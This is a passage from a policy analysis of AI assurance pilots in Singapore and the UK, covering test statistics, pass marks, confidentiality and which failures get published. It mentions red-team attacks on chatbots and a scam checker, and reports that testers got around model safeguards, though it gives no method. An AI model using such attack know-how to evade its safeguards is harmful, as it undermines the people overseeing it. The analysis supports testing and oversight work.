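Live Testing avoids most of these difficulties because the inputs come from the firm's real customers. But it covers only a few months of customers and market conditions. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation asked what would happen if conditions changed and the model couldn't adapt fast enough.

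### How many tests to run

A system can pass every test and still fail in use. If it fails in a share *p* of uses, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss the problem is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 tests, roughly the number that most testers ran in Singapore, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but can't rule out a rate close to that. A chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day might still get nearly 100 wrong.

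If a system passes every test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of tests, at 95% confidence.

| Tests without a failure | The failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 436 (SmartGuideline) | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The formula also shows that Safeer Mohiuddin's estimate of 10,000 prompts to detect a one-in-10,000 failure is too low. That many prompts will produce one such failure on average, but more than a third of such tests would produce none, because 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. The 99.99% confidence he promises requires about 92,000 prompts, found by solving 0.9999ⁿ = 0.0001, and 95% confidence requires about 30,000.

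The mistake understates the resources needed for thorough testing by a factor of nine. The correct figure strengthens Mohiuddin's main argument that testers can't find rare faults by brute force and should simulate unusual situations instead.

All these numbers apply to one risk at a time. A tester who divides 300 cases equally among six risks has 50 for each, and a clean result on any of them leaves room for a failure rate of about 6%. The numbers also hold only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Resaro, which tested an anti-money-laundering assistant made by Tookitaki, altered 100 ordinary queries by introducing errors and tampering with missing values. This is a good way to find faults, but an assistant that fails on one version of a query will often fail on the others, so 1,000 versions of 100 queries are less informative than 1,000 separate queries. Results from deliberate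 attacks are even harder to turn into a failure rate, because nobody knows how often real users will attempt them.

The right number of tests also depends on what the tester wants to show. AutoMedica calculated its sample size in advance, which is good practice. It expected no invented answers from SmartGuideline and about 5% from ChatGPT-4o, so it needed 203 answers from each to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. It collected 436 from each. That was more than enough to show that SmartGuideline was better than ChatGPT-4o, but not enough to show that it was safe. A tool that invented one answer in 200 would have an 11% chance of answering all 436 questions without inventing anything.

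### What counts as a pass

Singapore's sponsors set no pass mark, so deployers and testers decided for themselves what a good result was. In the Sandbox, IMDA asks participants to describe how they separated good results from bad ones, but it doesn't ask them in its guide to fix the threshold before testing. A deployer could therefore see a score of 91% and then set the threshold at 90%, which guarantees a pass.

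Financial firms are unsure how well an AI system must perform. Respondents to the FCA's consultation asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or 95% was needed, and how this should vary with the use. They also asked whether an AI system should have to match the people who do the job now or do much better. One firm observed that people tend to expect near-perfection from AI even when it already does better than a human reasonably could. Live Testing is meant to explore "output-driven validation", according to the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025). The answers to these questions will matter a good deal there, because judging a system by its outputs requires someone to decide which outputs are good enough.

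In a small test, chance often determines whether a system near the pass mark passes. Suppose the pass mark is at least 95 correct answers out of 100. A system that answers 95% of questions correctly in the long run will fail about 38% of the time, while one that answers 90% correctly will pass about 6% of the time. If the deployer can take the test five times and report the best result, the weaker system's chance of passing rises to about one in four.

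Experts in the Airlock's second phase disagreed about how accurate automated transcription should be. Some members of its expert committee thought it might need to make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians pointed out that doctors couldn't be guaranteed to be more than 99% accurate either. Tortus's note-taker had a precision of 0.989 in real-world testing. If that means 1.1 errors in 100, it narrowly fails the committee members' standard but may be about as good as a doctor. Participants preferred a measure that combined the frequency and severity of errors, since a wrong dose matters more than a misspelt name. The MHRA concluded that thresholds should be clinically meaningful as well as statistically detectable.

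### The Common Criteria

Buyers of computer security products have faced similar problems since the 1990s. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, a manufacturer can obtain a government-backed certificate for a product such as a firewall or an operating system. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which states what the evaluation covers, which threats the product should resist and what the evaluators may assume about its surroundings. It then chooses and pays a laboratory that the national authority has approved. The laboratory checks the product against the security target, and the authority reviews the laboratory's work before issuing the certificate.

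A certificate therefore meant that the product did what its manufacturer claimed, under conditions the manufacturer had described. A manufacturer could leave a weak part of the product out of the security target. The scheme's seven assurance levels describe how thoroughly a laboratory checked the claims, but a buyer could easily take a higher level to mean a more secure product.

In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level-four certificate, then the highest level that governments recognised across borders. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro pointed out that the evaluation assumed that users were not hostile and that the system was well managed. Few computers connected to the internet meet those conditions.

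In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University showed that they could collect card details and PINs from two widely used payment terminals, both of which had passed official security evaluations. The terminals' individual protections mostly worked as intended, but they were poorly combined and left a connection exposed. The researchers also criticised the incentives of a certification process in which the manufacturer picks the evaluator.

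The main response has been the protection profile, a standard set of threats and requirements for one type of product. Government agencies wrote many of the early profiles, and international groups that include manufacturers have written others. A manufacturer that claims to meet a profile can't leave out the threats it finds inconvenient. The American scheme began accepting only products that conform to an approved profile. In 2014 the participating governments agreed to limit their recognition of each other's certificates mostly to those based on jointly developed profiles. They agreed to recognise other certificates only at the two lowest levels.

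With a profile, the individual manufacturer no longer chooses the threats, but whoever writes the profile may choose badly. The generous assumptions about Windows 2000's users came from a profile published by the US National Security Agency. Profiles also take a long time to write and work best for mature types of product. A profile for customer-service chatbots seems feasible, but Singapore's 17 applications ranged from a coding assistant to a scam checker, and writing a separate profile for each would have taken far longer than the tests. Singapore's closest equivalent to a profile is IMDA's voluntary Starter Kit.

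### What only the deployer knows

The best argument for letting deployers choose which risks to test is that they understand their own setting. Checkmate, which runs the scam fact-checker, worried that criminals would trick it into labelling fraudulent messages as genuine. Synapxe, whose chatbot answers health questions, worried about what it might say about alcohol and mental health. The AI Verify Foundation adds that even experts find it hard to tell which of the many published AI risks apply to a particular application.

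This is a strong argument for letting deployers add risks to the list, but a much weaker one for letting them remove risks. Fourtitude's knowledge of Malaysia explains why its tests covered religious and racial offence. But a tester doesn't need local knowledge to see that a chatbot might leak data, and usually knows more about security than the deployer does.

Deployers can also be wrong about their own products. Numan, which makes the weight-management assistant in the Airlock's second phase, took part in a workshop that examined how the assistant's features worked together. Each feature seemed low-risk by itself, but the combination changed participants' view of the product from a wellness tool to a medical device. A company that assesses features one at a time as it adds them could easily miss this.

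The people a system affects may have different priorities from its deployer. A rejected job candidate cares more about bias than about how quickly a screening tool works. MIND Interview had its screening tool tested for bias by sex and race, but recruitment laws in many countries gave it a reason to. Where the law gives no such reason, the deployer is free to leave that kind of risk out of the tests. The Airlock invited patient and public representatives to workshops in its second phase, though Woodnewton's evaluation still called for more patient involvement.

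A team with 50 to 100 hours can't test everything, so time is a legitimate reason for a short list of risks to test. A short list does little harm if readers can see which risks the deployer left out and why. Singapore's chart of untested risks is therefore useful, but it gives only totals, so a client of one of the 17 deployers can't tell which risks that deployer thought important and did not test. Neither British programme has published an equivalent chart.

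## Who writes up the results and what may be published

Singapore's pilot was set up to learn how each deployer saw its risks. The AI Verify Foundation could therefore presumably have shown which deployer left which risk untested, but it chose to publish totals. So what the public learns from a pilot depends partly on decisions made after the testing about who sees the results, who drafts the report, who can veto parts of the text and who decides whether to publish it.

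A party can hold one of these powers without the others. Suppose a tester finds that a bank's chatbot misleads one customer in 20. If the regulator sees that figure but the bank can veto the text, the regulator can act on the fault, but the bank's customers may never hear of it. If the tester drafts the report but the bank decides whether to publish it, the bank may withhold an honest report. A sponsor that publishes without seeing any results can't suppress a bad one, but it can't notice when a participant leaves one out.

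| Power | Singapore | AI Airlock | AI Live Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the results | Deployer and tester | Company and MHRA, though the MHRA did not see the pilot's test data | Firm, FCA and Advai evaluate the findings together |
| Drafting the report | Sponsors write the main report, and participants provide case studies | Companies write case study reports, and the MHRA writes the published synthesis | FCA, with contributions from Advai |
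| Vetoing text | Not stated, but the sponsors took testers' concerns into account | Unclear | Firm's consent generally needed for confidential information that identifies it |
| Deciding whether to publish | Sponsors for the main report, and unstated for the results | MHRA | FCA |

The veto is the hardest of the four to trace, because an undisclosed veto leaves a report that looks complete. Readers can make allowances for a veto if the authors disclose it, as METR did when it opened its October assessment of Anthropic with a note on redactions.

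### What Singapore's participants publish

The sponsors sought no access to the pilot's results, and this became a standing rule in the Sandbox. According to IMDA, the sponsors or another regulator will receive results only if the deployer or the tester explicitly asks to share them and the recipient agrees. IMDA's guide doesn't specify whether a tester could make this request against the deployer's wishes, which would presumably depend on their contract.

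Participants still have to publish something. IMDA gives them a fixed set of headings:

- the industry and the use of the application
- its technical design, including the underlying model, the database and any extra training
- the risks they considered
- the tests they chose
- how they ran the tests, including the tools, the metrics and the threshold for a good result
- the difficulties they met
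- the time and resources that each party spent

IMDA describes these as "limited details (not actual test results)". They include a deployer's target of 95% accuracy, but not whether its application met that target.

Under this arrangement, nobody can accuse the sponsors of hiding a bad result or force them to release one, and companies have less to fear from joining. But the sponsors also can't check a case study against the results behind it. If a deployer and its tester describe the easy parts of a test at length and pass over the part that went badly, the sponsors have no figures that would reveal it.

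Regulators may learn even less. IMDA says that other Singapore regulators may take part in the Sandbox, at least as observers, but that participants can avoid having them there. Although almost all the applications in the pilot were already in use, none of its ground rules required a tester who found a dangerous fault to tell anyone except the deployer. The pilot relied on the deployer to respond sensibly. A deployer would usually want to fix such a fault, and other laws might require it to report one.

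Three of the 17 deployers also kept their names out of the report: a European financial institution, an insurer and a high-tech manufacturer. The drug company MSD gave its name but kept its application secret. The AI Verify Foundation names UOB as one of PwC's two clients in most of the report but calls the client "MNC Bank" in a table of evaluation methods, perhaps because an earlier draft kept the bank anonymous. It also lists the insurer as "Confidential" in one table and as "Insurer" in another. Neither inconsistency seems to have done any harm, but they show how easily a small programme can reveal a participant's identity by accident.

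### Testing firms as authors

Some testers also worried about revealing too much of their own methods, particularly for hostile testing, or of the applications' internal design. The AI Verify Foundation says it took these concerns into account when drafting the report. Withholding a method is reasonable in a single case, because a testing firm may have spent years building its set of attacks. But the pilot's sponsors had already given up publishing the results, so methods were the main thing left to publish. Readers can learn little from a case where the tester's method is secret too.

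Testing firms also wrote all four guest articles in the report, and all four named people quoted on what should happen next come from such firms. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI recommends simulation, which his firm used on Changi Airport's chatbot. David Sully of Advai recommends adversarial testing, his firm's speciality, as "the way to truly understand AI systems". Leigh Bates of PwC writes about using one LLM to judge another's answers, and mentions that PwC has built testing toolkits this way. Shahul E.S. of Ragas explains how to check automated scores against human judgement.

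These people know the work, and a byline lets readers allow for their interests. Bates's article is also fairly balanced. It advises against relying on LLM judges alone and lists several of their drawbacks. One is that a judge may be biased if it uses the same model as the application it assesses, or a related one. Bates adds that PwC has not observed this bias in its own assessments so far. Readers can't check that claim, because the results of such assessments are normally confidential. The sponsors could not have checked it against the results of PwC's two tests in the pilot either, because they chose not to see them.

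Sponsors also need to edit text that carries someone else's byline. The sponsors published Mohiuddin's mistaken estimate of 10,000 prompts, which they could have checked without any confidential data.

### Who writes the Airlock's reports

The AI Airlock is much more open about results. Each company in the pilot produced a case study report, and the MHRA published a 77-page synthesis under its own name. The synthesis names the companies and their products and gives many of the figures, including the number of invented answers from SmartGuideline and from the model it was compared with. Singapore's main report contains no comparable detail.

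The first account of each project came from the company whose product was involved. The MHRA could question the company's interpretation, compare it with what experts had said in the workshops, and decide what to include, but it could not recalculate the figures, because it had not seen the data. Readers who see the MHRA's name on the publication's cover may assume that the agency measured the error rates itself.

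The Philips case study carries a disclaimer that its results do not imply any deficiency in the company's product. This is fair, since the project did not assess the product's clinical accuracy, but it also means the results can't show that the product is sound. The disclaimer suggests a useful alternative to withholding results. Companies often object to publication because they expect readers to mistake an experiment for an evaluation of the product, and a sentence explaining what the experiment measured solves most of that problem.

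The Airlock's board and committee members signed confidentiality agreements and declared their interests. The agreements make it easier for a company to discuss an unfinished product in front of outside experts, some of whom may also advise its competitors. But they may also prevent an expert who thinks the published account is too kind to a company from citing the evidence. Declarations of interest help the MHRA decide who should stay out of a discussion, but they help readers only if the agency publishes them, as the Australian age-checking trial did with its register of conflicts.

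### What the FCA has published

The FCA has published two collections of examples this autumn, but not yet its evaluation of AI Live Testing. The first collection, on good and poor practice, came out on 19 October 2026. It draws on Live Testing, the Supercharged Sandbox, the FCA's supervisory work and its discussions with industry. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the collection's three main subjects as the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The collection is guidance on how to apply existing rules and was not meant to report on tests of particular systems. Unless an example identifies its origin, readers can't tell whether it came from a volunteer in Live Testing or from a firm under ordinary FCA supervision.

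A month later, the FCA (2026) launched an online platform with real-world examples of AI adoption, which it says will help firms identify "emerging trends and opportunities". A resource for firms considering AI is naturally biased towards projects that went well. The FCA reports that its consultation on Live Testing had already drawn "repeated calls for publicising success stories", including anonymised case studies. It does not report similar calls for publishing failures, though a few firms wanted protection for those that disclosed them.

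In September 2025 the FCA committed to publishing an evaluation of the programme, saying it wanted to be transparent "with the wider industry". The evaluation is the document most likely to show what happened in the tests, but the FCA did not say who would write it or how much it would contain about each firm. Readers will need to know whether Advai contributed to it, because evaluating the programme partly means evaluating Advai's work.

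The consultation shows how hard it can be to trace views in an official summary. Advai responded, as did NatWest and Palindrome, which later won places in the programme. The FCA used respondents' own wording where feasible but did not attribute it. It reported that "a significant number of respondents" urged it to emphasise stress tests and hostile inputs, the kind of testing that Advai sells, but readers cannot tell from the summary whether Advai was among them.

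Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 generally stops the FCA from disclosing confidential information about a firm's affairs without consent. It does not cover information that is already public, or summaries that reveal nothing about any particular firm. So the FCA can describe a common weakness in banks' chatbots, but would normally need a bank's permission to publish that bank's error rate. This may be why it prefers collections of examples. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the regulator has detected failings at more than 200 financial companies. A total like this lets the FCA warn the industry without identifying any firm.

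Freedom of information law does not override that restriction, but it limits what the FCA can promise about other material. The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) warned that the regulator might have to disclose even confidential responses to the consultation. A firm can waive its protection under section 348, and the FCA is free to ask for that consent when the firm applies, before anyone knows the test's result.

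### When confidentiality is justified

Companies and testers give three main reasons for keeping a test confidential: trade secrets, security and candour. Each reason applies to different information, and a programme that treats all three as grounds for withholding results will withhold too much.

#### Trade secrets

A competitor could learn a lot from a deployer's instructions to its model, a tester's library of attacks or the detailed design of an application, but it would learn almost nothing about how to build a better product from knowing that an application gives wrong answers 3% of the time. The competitor might use that error rate to win the deployer's customers, but a deployer that withholds it for that reason is protecting its sales rather than an invention.

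The Sandbox's own rules make it doubtful that results are withheld to protect trade secrets. IMDA expects participants to publish an outline of their application's design, which model it uses, and whether they trained that model further. A competitor would find these details more useful than the accuracy score, which stays private.

Secrecy about methods is easier to justify, but it weakens any published result. A score for "faithfulness" means little unless readers know which version of the measure the tester used. A tester can usually explain what it measured, how many cases it ran and how it scored them without releasing the cases. If even that would reveal too much, someone independent of both firms should review the method privately and publish an opinion on it.

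A bank that wants its chatbot's error rate kept private may be asking a supplier to disclose the same figure. Respondents told the FCA that suppliers of AI models may be unable or unwilling to disclose their margins of error or the known biases in their training data. This makes it difficult for a firm that buys a model to explain its decisions or assess the risks, and some firms respond by using only models they have built themselves.

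Confidentiality can also interfere with the test. The AI Verify Foundation found that confidentiality, privacy or security constraints caused difficulties in five of the 17 applications in Singapore's pilot. These constraints affected testers' access to data, to the instructions that deployers had given their models and sometimes to the application itself. A deployer that withholds these from its tester will get a less thorough test, whatever the two later publish.

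#### Security

Advai improved its attacks on Checkmate's scam fact-checker by using its knowledge of how the system passed work from one step to the next. A criminal could use the same knowledge to get a fraudulent message labelled as genuine. There is a good case for never publishing the exact attacks, and for saying nothing about a serious weakness until the deployer has had time to fix it.

That is an argument for delaying publication. Security researchers have long done this with flaws in ordinary software. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. AI applications may need longer, because an attack that works on one chatbot may work on others built on the same model, and the deployer often can't repair the model itself. But after a few months, a tester could still report that it had found a serious weakness,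 how often its attacks succeeded, and whether the deployer had fixed the weakness.

Security is also irrelevant to many of the tests. If a tool for summarising medical reports miscounts polyps, patients are at risk even if nobody attacks it, and publishing the error rate doesn't help an attacker. Most of the applications in Singapore's pilot were tested for accuracy, and security is a weak reason to withhold those results.

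#### Candour

A company that expects every fault to become public may tell the tester less about its system, or steer the test towards what the system does well. Both the sponsor and the company would then learn less. This is the most serious of the three arguments because it concerns the result, not just a detail of the method.

Companies may fear the regulator or the press, though, and these fears call for different remedies. Respondents told the FCA that Live Testing should be separate from its supervision of firms. A small number wanted a "safe harbour", in which firms that shared their findings, including failures, would receive "proportionate regulatory comfort". Their concern has some basis, since Latham & Watkins expects the FCA's scrutiny of AI to increase. It advises firms to compare their own uses of AI with the FCA's examples of good and poor practice, some of which come from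 Live Testing. A firm might hesitate to volunteer a failure that could become one of those examples. A safe harbour would protect the firm from punishment, but the failure could still become public.

Removing a firm's name before publication can also help it to be candid. Since 1976, NASA has run a reporting system for American aviation that works this way. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report their own mistakes and near-accidents, NASA's staff remove identifying details, and many reports go into a public database. The FCA's respondents suggested similar ideas, such as a store of anonymised reports on AI incidents and a published range of performance for systems with similar uses.

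Anonymity works well in aviation because there are so many pilots, but Live Testing has had only 15 places, and the FCA has published the firms' names and many of their uses of AI. Most readers would trace an anonymous case study about credit score insights to Experian, a credit reference agency in the second cohort. Publishing a range for similar systems would be safer, but there may be only one or two systems of each kind.

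In a small programme, the need for companies to be candid can sometimes justify withholding a result as well as the company's name, at least while the company is still working on the fault. The case is good for a prototype that no customer has used, but much weaker for a system that already gives people financial advice, because those people bear the risk if the company is slow to fix it.

Sponsors should also not assume that organisations need confidentiality when they may want it only out of habit. Only 34 of the 67 organisations that responded to the FCA's consultation agreed to have their names published, although they were giving opinions about a proposed programme, not disclosing faults in their products. Some of the others may have had a good reason. But if a sponsor asks participants whether they want their results kept private, many will say yes without having one, and participants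 in Singapore's Sandbox don't even have to request privacy.

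## Whether bad results appear in the published record

Singapore's participants get confidentiality by default, and the Airlock's companies write the first account of their own tests. Both arrangements make it easy for bad results to go unpublished. How often this happens depends partly on whether the failure is in the product, the test method or the programme. For example, a chatbot may give a wrong answer, a standard set of questions may miss faults that an expert would find, or a programme may allow too little time to answer the question it was set up to answer. Companies have the most to lose from publishing product failures, and sponsors from publishing programme failures. Publishing method failures harms hardly anyone, so they should be the easiest to find in the published record.

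The table counts three kinds of failure in the published accounts of four of Singapore's 17 pilot studies and all four projects in the Airlock's pilot. A product failure is a fault in an identifiable application's output, or in how people used it. A method failure is a test, data set or way of scoring that broke down or gave a misleading answer, but not one that merely took extra work. A programme failure is a question left open, according to the account, for lack of time or resources. The table excludes general warnings and faults in products brought in for comparison.

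| Study | Product failure | Method failure | Programme failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital | Extracted wrong facts (no rate given) | Tester's code missed some unusual cases | None |
| Changi Airport | None | Tester's upgrade broke the test scripts | None |
| CheckMate | None | Standard test sets were a weak guide to robustness | None |
| Tookitaki | None | None | None |
| Philips | None | Automated judge often disagreed with radiologists | No time to assess clinical accuracy |
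| AutoMedica | Left 5 of 436 questions unanswered | None | No time for a comparison with doctors' usual practice |
| OncoFlow | Invented content at a rate of 3.4% | None | None |
| Newton's Tree | Signs of over-reliance on AI at one hospital | None | None |

Singapore's four studies fit the prediction, with three method failures, one product failure and no programme failures. The Airlock's studies do not fit it, with one method failure, three product failures and two programme failures. Eight studies is a small sample, and a stricter or looser rule would change some of these counts. But most of the Airlock's product failures are reported with figures, while Singapore's single product failure is not.

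### Singapore's missing numbers

The hospital's failure is the most informative of the Singapore results. *Medical Report Summarisation* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) reports that the tool was significantly less accurate when asked for all eight facts at once than when asked for them one at a time. Its reasons for a recommendation were also sometimes unclear when compared with the guidelines. These findings are useful to a developer, but a doctor deciding how far to trust the summaries would need to know whether the tool got one report in 100 wrong or one in five.

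In the other three studies, the testers produced numbers that outsiders can't see. PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to Changi Airport's chatbot and scored each reply from −2, a complete refusal, to +4, detailed harmful information. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) defines a successful attack as one scoring 3 or more but does not report how many succeeded. Guardrails AI, the chatbot's other tester, gave the airport a dashboard with a failure rate for each topic. Resaro tested Tookitaki's assistant on 400 written case summaries and 300 queries, and measured how many facts it got right and how many it left out. The AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) gives neither figure.

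CheckMate's scam checker is the only one of the four products to receive an overall verdict, and it is positive. The AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) describes the product as "resilient to a variety of adversarial attack vectors". Advai ran 450 ready-made prompts and 386 written by its experts, then had an LLM write 380 more, which came to 1,112 queries with repeats. The last stage was meant to estimate how often the failures found by the experts would occur. The experts probably did find failures, since that stage needed some to work from, but the case study doesn't report a rate for them.

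Some product faults are also reported as testing difficulties. The AI Verify Foundation lists the repeatability of results as a testing difficulty in three of the 17 applications, because the same application gave different responses to the same input. A customer who gets two answers to the same question would consider that a fault in the product. Other failures are reported without naming the product. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* mentions that one model could pass or fail hallucination tests depending on the system around it, but doesn't identify a system that failed. Shameek Kundu, who then led the foundation, made the broadest criticism. In EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, he says the technology "is not good enough for us to blindly trust". He was presumably drawing on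 the pilot's findings, but a customer of one of the 17 deployers can't tell whether he had that deployer's product in mind.

The Sandbox has since added 13 studies, which the AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists alongside the pilot's 17. The total matches the programme's own count of tests, so no completed test seems to be missing, though both numbers may leave out tests that the partners abandoned. IMDA's case studies omit test results, so these 13 probably contain lessons about method and few product failures. For example, Fourtitude and its tester, Dynamo AI, told a meeting described in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* that a deployer can't "copy-paste" safeguards from one setting to another. Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and NCS each returned with a second application, which suggests that they found the testing useful. The new applications include a chatbot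 for children, whose parents have at least as much interest in the results as the developer does.

### The Airlock's results

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline invented no answers in 436 tests, while ChatGPT-4o invented 23. SmartGuideline's true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. ChatGPT-4o's rate was 5.3%, plus or minus about two percentage points. Even with SmartGuideline at the top of its range and ChatGPT-4o at the bottom, ChatGPT-4o would invent answers more than four times as often.

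SmartGuideline did less well on consistency. AutoMedica asked it 1,000 questions ten times each, and the repeated answers had much the same meaning but often different wording. The MHRA's summary nevertheless calls the outputs "deterministic", which normally means that they are identical each time. In a separate session with 19 trainee GPs, 28% of those who rated the answers saw potential for bias, which they mostly blamed on the underlying guidelines.

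OncoFlow's cancer-care tool invented content at a rate of 3.4%, which the MHRA describes as low. Its best version extracted clinical data with up to 90% accuracy. The tool found the right passage in treatment guidelines 92% of the time and matched drug protocols correctly every time, but it tended to overgeneralise when the guidelines had gaps. OncoFlow's result qualifies the MHRA's advice to encourage looking up passages before recommending a treatment, a technique SmartGuideline also uses. The technique probably reduces invented content, but SmartGuideline's rate of zero doesn't show that the technique prevents it.

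Newton's Tree's project found a possible sign that readers of chest X-rays were relying too much on an AI system, which would be a serious concern for a hospital. The project compared how often readers in Glasgow and Leeds agreed with the system's suggestions. Agreement rose over time in Glasgow and stayed level in Leeds. The MHRA's summary states that the project "identified a pattern of over-reliance", but the case study says only that the trend "may suggest" a susceptibility to it. The case study's wording fits the evidence better. Each site had four readers, so one person could have produced the trend. The Glasgow readers were all trainees and sometimes worked nights, while in Leeds three of the four had over ten years' experience and all worked office hours. Agreement can also rise because readers learn that the AI is usually right. The analysis was also interim. The study had expected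 close to 3,000 patients, and the MHRA's summary mentions 180 reviewed reports.

The Philips project is mostly a record of method failures, including the overlap between its test data and the LLM's training data. Two radiologists reviewed the automated judge's scores for accuracy, clarity, completeness and grounding in the source, and disagreed with 138 of 560, about a quarter. The radiologists' judgments were not a firm standard either, since their own ratings showed no significant agreement with each other in an earlier exercise with 20 pairs of reports.

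One result from this project seems to be missing. Philips planted errors in 20 real and 20 artificial reports, such as swapping left for right, to see whether the judge would notice. This produced 100 altered versions of each set. This was the project's most direct test of the judge, but the results section gives no detection rate. The MHRA says only that the judge needs refinement "to better identify clinically significant errors", which suggests that it missed some.

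Tortus AI's tests measured a fault in its software, which the second phase's workshop-only projects could not have done. The company reports the results in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), a collection of the companies' own accounts. Its note-taker sometimes produced output outside its intended purpose, such as content that nobody had mentioned in the consultation. A safeguard called The Shell reduced such output from 2.2% to 0.3% of text passages in virtual tests, but only from 2.9% to 1.3% in real use. The notes also scored lower for precision in real use, at 0.989 against 0.998 in the virtual tests. If that score is the share of a note's content that the consultation supports, unsupported content was more than five times as common in real use.

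These figures help explain the MHRA's report that 39% of real notes contained out-of-scope material without safeguards and 20% with them. If a typical note has about 17 passages and faults are independent, faults in 2.9% of passages would affect 39% of notes, and faults in 1.3% would affect 20%. So the improvement probably came from The Shell, since the company's other safeguard, against manipulation by users, had little effect in real use.

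Based on the phase, the MHRA warns more generally that LLM-based devices without active safeguards may start operating outside their intended purpose, and that users may check a device less carefully as they get used to it being right. The second risk is a concern for Tortus, which relies on clinicians to review every note.

The Airlock's companies deserve credit for publishing figures like these about their own products, but the worst figure in each account is usually for something other than the product the company wants to sell. The 23 invented answers came from ChatGPT-4o, and SmartGuideline's 35 unanswered questions came from an early version. OncoFlow's worst performer was an older technique that it rejected, Newton's Tree found fault with how doctors used other companies' AI, and Tortus's highest rates are for its note-taker with the safeguard off. Each comparison has a good scientific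 reason. But these are also the kinds of failure that a company can most comfortably publish, so their publication is little evidence of whether it would publish a serious fault in its current product.

### What silence tells a reader

Suppose 100 companies each have a system tested, and 40 of the systems turn out to be faulty. Suppose also that publishing the results is voluntary, and that 80% of the companies with sound systems publish but only 10% of those with faulty ones do.

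| | Publish | Stay silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound systems | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Faulty systems | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Share faulty | 8% | 75% | 40% |

A customer who knows these habits can learn a lot when a company publishes no result. The customer should put the chance that the company's system is faulty at 40% before looking for a result and at 75% after finding none.

If nobody may publish, the chance that a silent company has a faulty system stays at 40%. A ban on publishing therefore protects companies with faulty systems and harms those with sound ones, which can no longer stand out by publishing their results. Readers also learn less from a company's silence when the two groups publish at similar rates. If 60% of the companies with faulty systems published, only 57% of the silent companies would have a faulty system.

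In the early 1980s, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately that when disclosure is free and truthful, and customers assume the worst of any company that stays silent, nearly every company will disclose. The best companies disclose to avoid being mistaken for the rest, then the next best do the same, until only the worst have a reason to stay silent. Real customers are more trusting. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people who received no information were not suspicious enough of the senders who had withheld it, and the senders took advantage of this.

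Almost nobody in Singapore's programme publishes results. The airport's silence about its chatbot's failure rate is therefore no reason to think the rate is high, since Tookitaki and the hospital are silent too. CheckMate's good verdict complicates this a little, because if participants may say that a test went well, those who don't start to look worse, including any that kept quiet only because they thought the rules required it.

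A missing result is more informative in the Airlock, where companies do publish figures. The Philips study omits the detection rate but gives many less important numbers. This is a reason to trust the automated judge less, though a weak one because the team was short of time. Readers can only notice that a result is missing if the company mentions the test, as Philips did when it described the planted errors in its methods.

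### Government tests that name poor performers

Governments sometimes publish bad results about named products. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested face recognition software for more than two decades, in a programme now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers anywhere can submit software for free. The institute runs the software on its own computers, using photographs that the developers have not seen, and publishes the error rates under each developer's name.

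The differences between products can be large. In 2018 the institute reported on 127 algorithms. The best failed in only 0.2% of searches for a matching face, compared with 4% for the best in 2014, but others did far worse. A year later, the institute tested whether the accuracy of 189 algorithms from 99 developers differed between demographic groups. Many confused two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white.

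Some of the published failures concerned leading companies. *Wired* reported in 2019 that software from the French company Idemia wrongly matched about one in 1,000 pairs of Black women at a setting where it wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs of white women. Idemia replied, much as Philips does in its disclaimer, that it had not released the tested versions commercially, but this did not keep the figures out of the public record.

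The evaluation's design makes this openness possible. Developers know before they submit that their results will be public, so they can't decide whether to publish after seeing them. The institute holds the software, the photographs and the results, so it can report a failure without the company's cooperation. Everyone takes the same test, and each question has a correct answer, so a developer that does poorly has little basis for complaining about the conditions. Developers accept the risk because they can submit an improved version later and because government buyers read the rankings.

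The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models, moved more gradually towards naming them. In its first published results, in May 2024, it identified five models only by colours and reported that all of them were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get around their safeguards. That November, it published a joint evaluation with its American counterpart of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that testers could usually get around the model's safeguards. By 2026 it was regularly reporting on models by name.

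The institute belongs to DSIT, the ministry that promotes the British assurance industry, so a government can want adoption and still publish bad results by name. Its staff design and run their own tests, so the results don't belong to a tester and its client. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can also repeat much of the work, and a developer therefore gains little from having a weakness left out. But the institute depends on developers' goodwill to test models before release, which gives it a reason for tact that the face recognition programme doesn't have.

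Neither arrangement would transfer easily to the pilots. Singapore's 17 applications did different jobs, so it would be meaningless to rank the hospital's summaries against a coding assistant. A deployer may also be the only user of its application, in which case it has no customers to win by doing well in a public test. These are good reasons not to rank the applications, but weaker reasons to withhold an individual application's error rate. A reader could understand how often the hospital's tool matched its specialists' answers without comparing it to another tool.

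### When the purpose is to improve methods

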